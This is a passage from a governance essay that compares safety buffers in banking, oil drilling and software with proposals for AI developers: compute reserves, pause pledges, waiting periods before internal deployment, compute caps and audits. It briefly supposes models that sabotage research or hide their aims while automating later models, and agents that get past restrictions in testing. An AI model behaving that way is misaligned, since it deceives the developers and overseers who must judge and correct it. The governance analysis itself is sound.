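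Regulators raise a second buffer in good times, when banks lend freely, and release it in bad ones. The Bank of England cut the buffer's rate from 1 percent to zero in March 2020, as the pandemic began.

Banks were reluctant to use the first buffer because they worried that investors would take a fall in capital as a sign of trouble, and the limits on dividends made that worse. A review by the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, found signs that banks with little capital above their buffers lent less during the pandemic. A bank that treats 7 percent as the real minimum has no more usable slack than a bank with a 7 percent requirement and no buffer.

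An AI developer could adapt the design by keeping a reserve of chips for safety investigations. Safety staff could use the chips immediately after an alarm, and the company could not start another large training run until it had refilled the reserve. This rule would give executives a reason to refill it, but might also tempt them to discourage investigations that used many chips.

### Permission to stop work

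Money and engineers help only if someone is allowed to interrupt production to use them. Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job that looks dangerous, much as the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing. US rules for offshore oil and gas have required it since 2013. They cover contractors as well as employees, forbid reprisals, and require operators to have a procedure for deciding when work can resume.

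Stop-work authority often fails because people do not use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig had it in April 2010, but nobody stopped the job before the blowout that killed 11 of them. A worker who stops a job causes a visible delay to prevent an accident that might never have happened. Suppose a stop costs $50,000 and an accident would cost $10 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.5 percent. If workers stopped only jobs with exactly that risk, 199 of every 200 stops would, on average, prove unnecessary. If managers hold unnecessary stops against workers, the workers will soon no longer stop jobs at all.

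Stop-work rules also deal mainly with immediate danger. At the Texas City refinery, the unit that exploded had operated for decades without a flare, and a worker can hardly stop a job every day because of a decision senior managers made years ago.

### Error budgets

Software companies have a device that depends less on anyone's courage. Engineers at Google, who developed it for the company's online services, called it an error budget. The people who run a service agree in advance how much failure they will accept:

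allowed downtime = (1 − availability target) × length of the period

A target of 99.9 percent availability allows a service to be down for 0.1 percent of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A target of 99.99 percent allows just over four minutes.

Suppose the service fails for 25 minutes on day 3. Its developers have 18 minutes left in the budget and can still release new features. On day 12 a faulty release takes the service down for another 20 minutes, bringing the total to 45 and exceeding the budget. The developers then stop all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes, and work on reliability. If the budget covers the most recent 30 days, the first outage drops out of the count on day 33, so the halt lasts three weeks.

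The budget protects time for repairs once a limit agreed beforehand is reached, so nobody has to argue for a halt to releases on the day a new feature is due. Developers who want to release features also have a reason to prevent outages, because they lose the right to release after an outage. In Google's sample policy, the chief technology officer settles disputes about the count or what the policy requires.

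A company can still weaken the budget by lowering the target or by deciding that a slow service was not really down. The method also works only for failures that are frequent, small and reversible. An AI developer could apply it to events such as an agent getting past a restriction in testing, and halt training if they exceeded a set number in a month. It could not do this for catastrophes, because the acceptable number is zero and halting after the first would be too late. Because the developer can count only the incidents it detects, worse monitoring would make more of the budget appear to remain. BP had the same problem at Texas City when it paid bonuses for a low injury rate.

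### OpenAI's fifth

The best-known attempt to ring-fence compute for AI safety is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20 percent of its compute over four years to a safety team, which it has since dissolved. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to fulfilling the pledge and that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

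The pledge could have meant either a fifth of the company's 2023 chips every year or that same amount in total, spread over four years. Either way, the amount was fixed, while compute in the industry grows very fast, so a reader who took "20 percent" to mean a fifth of the company's current compute would have been wrong within months. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of what it had in July 2023 is only 2.5 percent of what it has in July 2026.

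The larger weakness was that the executives who had made the promise also decided each week who got chips. They could give the safety team fewer without anyone's consent, nobody outside could see how many it had, and the pledge set no penalty for breaking it. The Columbia board had tried to avoid this arrangement by taking control of the engineers' funding away from the managers who ran the program.

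### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic instead ring-fenced time by committing in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards the policy required. Other developers made similar promises, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features of such policies. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if other developers did not.

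Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

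METR's Chris Painter warned in the same article that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, later included the change in a list of Anthropic's failings, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces along with Amodei's reply. Calvin also complained that, to comply with the law, Anthropic had written a second, weaker policy that had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, and said the company's costly decisions in favor of safety far outweighed the ones Calvin had listed.

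This revision looks like a mixture of learning and drift by the test Barkett and colleagues proposed. The difficulty of testing models is new information, but Kaplan's main reason was what rivals were doing. Ring-fencing takes away flexibility because a company most needs a commitment when it is hardest to keep. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a promise the company would have broken under pressure was not protecting much, and that the company delayed training in November without such a promise.

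*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, is meant to remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too, so nobody would fall behind by being honest about a failed test. However, a voluntary version would rely on public pressure, which might not matter much to the developer with the most to gain from continuing.

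### Fourteen days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic made the narrower promise to wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps make the next one better. Amodei thinks that models could soon do this without human involvement. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will also carry out risk assessments for internal training.

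Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 60 days and Anthropic's own 14-day wait to competitive pressure. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time but, as far as the public knows, could also shorten it.

Two analyses used an AI Futures Project model to estimate how much such waits would slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, looked at when AI would fully automate AI research and then nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

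| Length of each wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delay can exceed a single wait because the developer has to wait again for each new model. It is still modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would therefore fall well short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped pacing would provide. The two analyses agree, but this is weak evidence, since both depend on the same model, and Lifland's estimates assume the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

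Lifland also estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining at two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The company continues its research during the delay, so it can then train the model with six weeks of better ideas. Such a delay therefore gives up less of a lead than its length suggests, but it also gains less time for safety work that has to stay ahead of capability.

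Testers now have at least 14 days to test a model before one especially risky use of it, regardless of schedule pressure. But a test of how an agent behaves over two weeks of continuous work would take up the whole period. If something odd happened on the last day, the testers would have to ask for more time, and Anthropic's own managers would decide whether to grant it.

### What to block, and for how long

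Many safety policies have focused on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why that is too late for some dangers. Before release, thieves can steal a model, employees can misuse it, and the model might sabotage research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a company could automate research on later models using one that, unknown to the company, is hiding its aims. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying release does not help with any of these dangers if internal work continues.

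*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by LessWrong user annawang (2026), makes a more detailed proposal. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of a model. For a set number of days afterward, the developer could use that version internally only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

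A company could claim that each new version was only slightly better than the last, so annawang's proposal compares each version with the last model that completed a wait. Small improvements would then eventually add up to enough to trigger the rule. Training could continue during the wait, because stopping it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. The fingerprint would prevent a company from testing one version and using another.

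The auditor could also grant an emergency waiver if a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had a newly trained model that could counter it. The auditor could then release the new model early, for that purpose only, and a public body would confirm or cancel the decision. American nuclear plants, by contrast, grant their own waivers from limits on working hours. Waivers are safer when granted by someone who gains nothing from production, though an auditor whom the developer pays and can replace might not meet that condition.

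Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would reverse part of this by barring a model from helping to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Many more people would then be looking for faults, and a company could not hide a big lead. The drawback is that a model with dangerous hacking or biological skills would reach the public first. Patel's rule gives outsiders time to learn about a model, while annawang's gives testers time before anyone depends on it. A law might need to treat models differently depending on which danger is greater.

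### A floor under safety research

Other proposals protect compute. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants developers to commit now to giving safety a quarter of their compute once their models score 205 on ECI, an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, according to ptd. The trigger depends on a rough extrapolation. ptd estimates that the worst AI attack so far cost $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when the strongest public model scored 169, and that the Chernobyl nuclear disaster cost $700 billion. If danger doubles with every five points, as ptd assumes, an AI attack would cost as much as Chernobyl when the strongest public model scores between 203 and 208.

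ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified, and the nuclear comparison is not much firmer, because the cost of building concrete containment says little about how many chips a safety researcher needs. The structure of the proposal is better than its numbers. A share grows with the company, unlike OpenAI's fixed amount, and a trigger set in advance means that nobody has to win the argument when the compute is most valuable. ptd admits that the floor would not be enough and hopes mainly to set a precedent.

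One objection to setting aside any fixed share for safety research is that nobody yet knows how productive that research will be. Gan tested this objection with a model in which companies commit to a constant share before they find out. Committing early did little harm in the model, unless the safety work also advanced capability.

That exception matters because a company under a 25 percent floor has a strong incentive to count work that does both. It might meet the floor by reclassifying existing projects, without running a single new safety experiment, or by running large, useless jobs. A floor protects only the amount of compute labeled as safety work, and a company that resents the floor can easily apply that label without doing useful safety work.

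### A cap on capability research

Larsen and Dean would instead cap the share of compute that goes to making models more capable at 15 percent from January 2027. In their hypothetical example of a slowdown, that share falls from 66 percent to 20, while the share used by customers rises from 19 percent to 51. Research that does not advance capability and programs that screen for misuse each rise to 11 percent.

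Any work that improves capability counts toward the cap, even if it also improves safety, so a company gains nothing by describing a dual-purpose project as safety research. But most of the compute in the example goes to customers, so the cap mainly protects time, and the company still decides how much safety research to do in that time.

Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI improving AI, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent disaster and would use the year to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any detail.

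Ring-fencing a safety margin depends on whether outsiders can check the figures. Under one method, a company logs every job run on its chips, including the job's owner, the type of chip, the hours, and the code or data involved. AI systems and people classify each job as capability work or not, and the company adds up the hours, adjusting for chip speed. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third party audits them.

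Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as harmless, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category were really capability research, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only 2 percent were, the chance would be 45 percent in a single report and 91 percent over four. These figures assume that a reader could recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which a clever employee would try to prevent.

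Larsen and Dean think this basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. A company could use chips outside the audited system, for example, or people could shade their classifications without explicitly lying. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. Larsen and Dean argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade the cap.

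If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows. That would matter in a close race. But 21 percent is still far below the 66 percent in the example, so an audit that accurate could confirm a large slowdown but couldn't reliably detect a company exceeding the cap by a few percentage points. No one has tested the method on a company that was trying to cheat.

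Waiting periods need the same kind of check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. A developer could keep to a 90-day wait on its main systems while using the new model elsewhere.

The two devices could also complement each other. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) credits caps with slowing progress immediately and deployment lags with longer-term benefits. The post slightly favors caps, but recommends ideally using both, and otherwise whichever is easier to get adopted.

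### What laws and agreements require

None of the main rules for AI developers sets a minimum share of compute for safety or a fixed wait before internal use. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

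The European Union comes closer to protecting slack. AI developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act, and signatories promise to give the people who manage the most serious risks adequate staff, money and compute. The code leaves signatories to work out what is adequate.

The American government has held back individual AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of another model. Officials acted with few rules and little transparency. Developers cannot plan a testing window around unpredictable decisions, and holding back a model does not pause the riskiest work if the company keeps using it internally.

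It is unclear whether existing law allows the government to impose a cap or a wait. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog replies that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or capability caps. The most likely legal bases are emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court has recently read narrowly, and a defense production law that nobody has used to slow a technology down.

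Lawsuits provide another incentive. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability is enough by itself, because incentives are misaligned when a catastrophe would cost more than the company could pay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, can make a voluntary promise binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must cover risks from internal use, and to follow it. Larsen and Dean suggest including compute reports in the framework until stronger laws exist. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, the state could fine it for breaking the rule. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that has just raised $81 billion. Anthropic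 could also remove the wait later if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.
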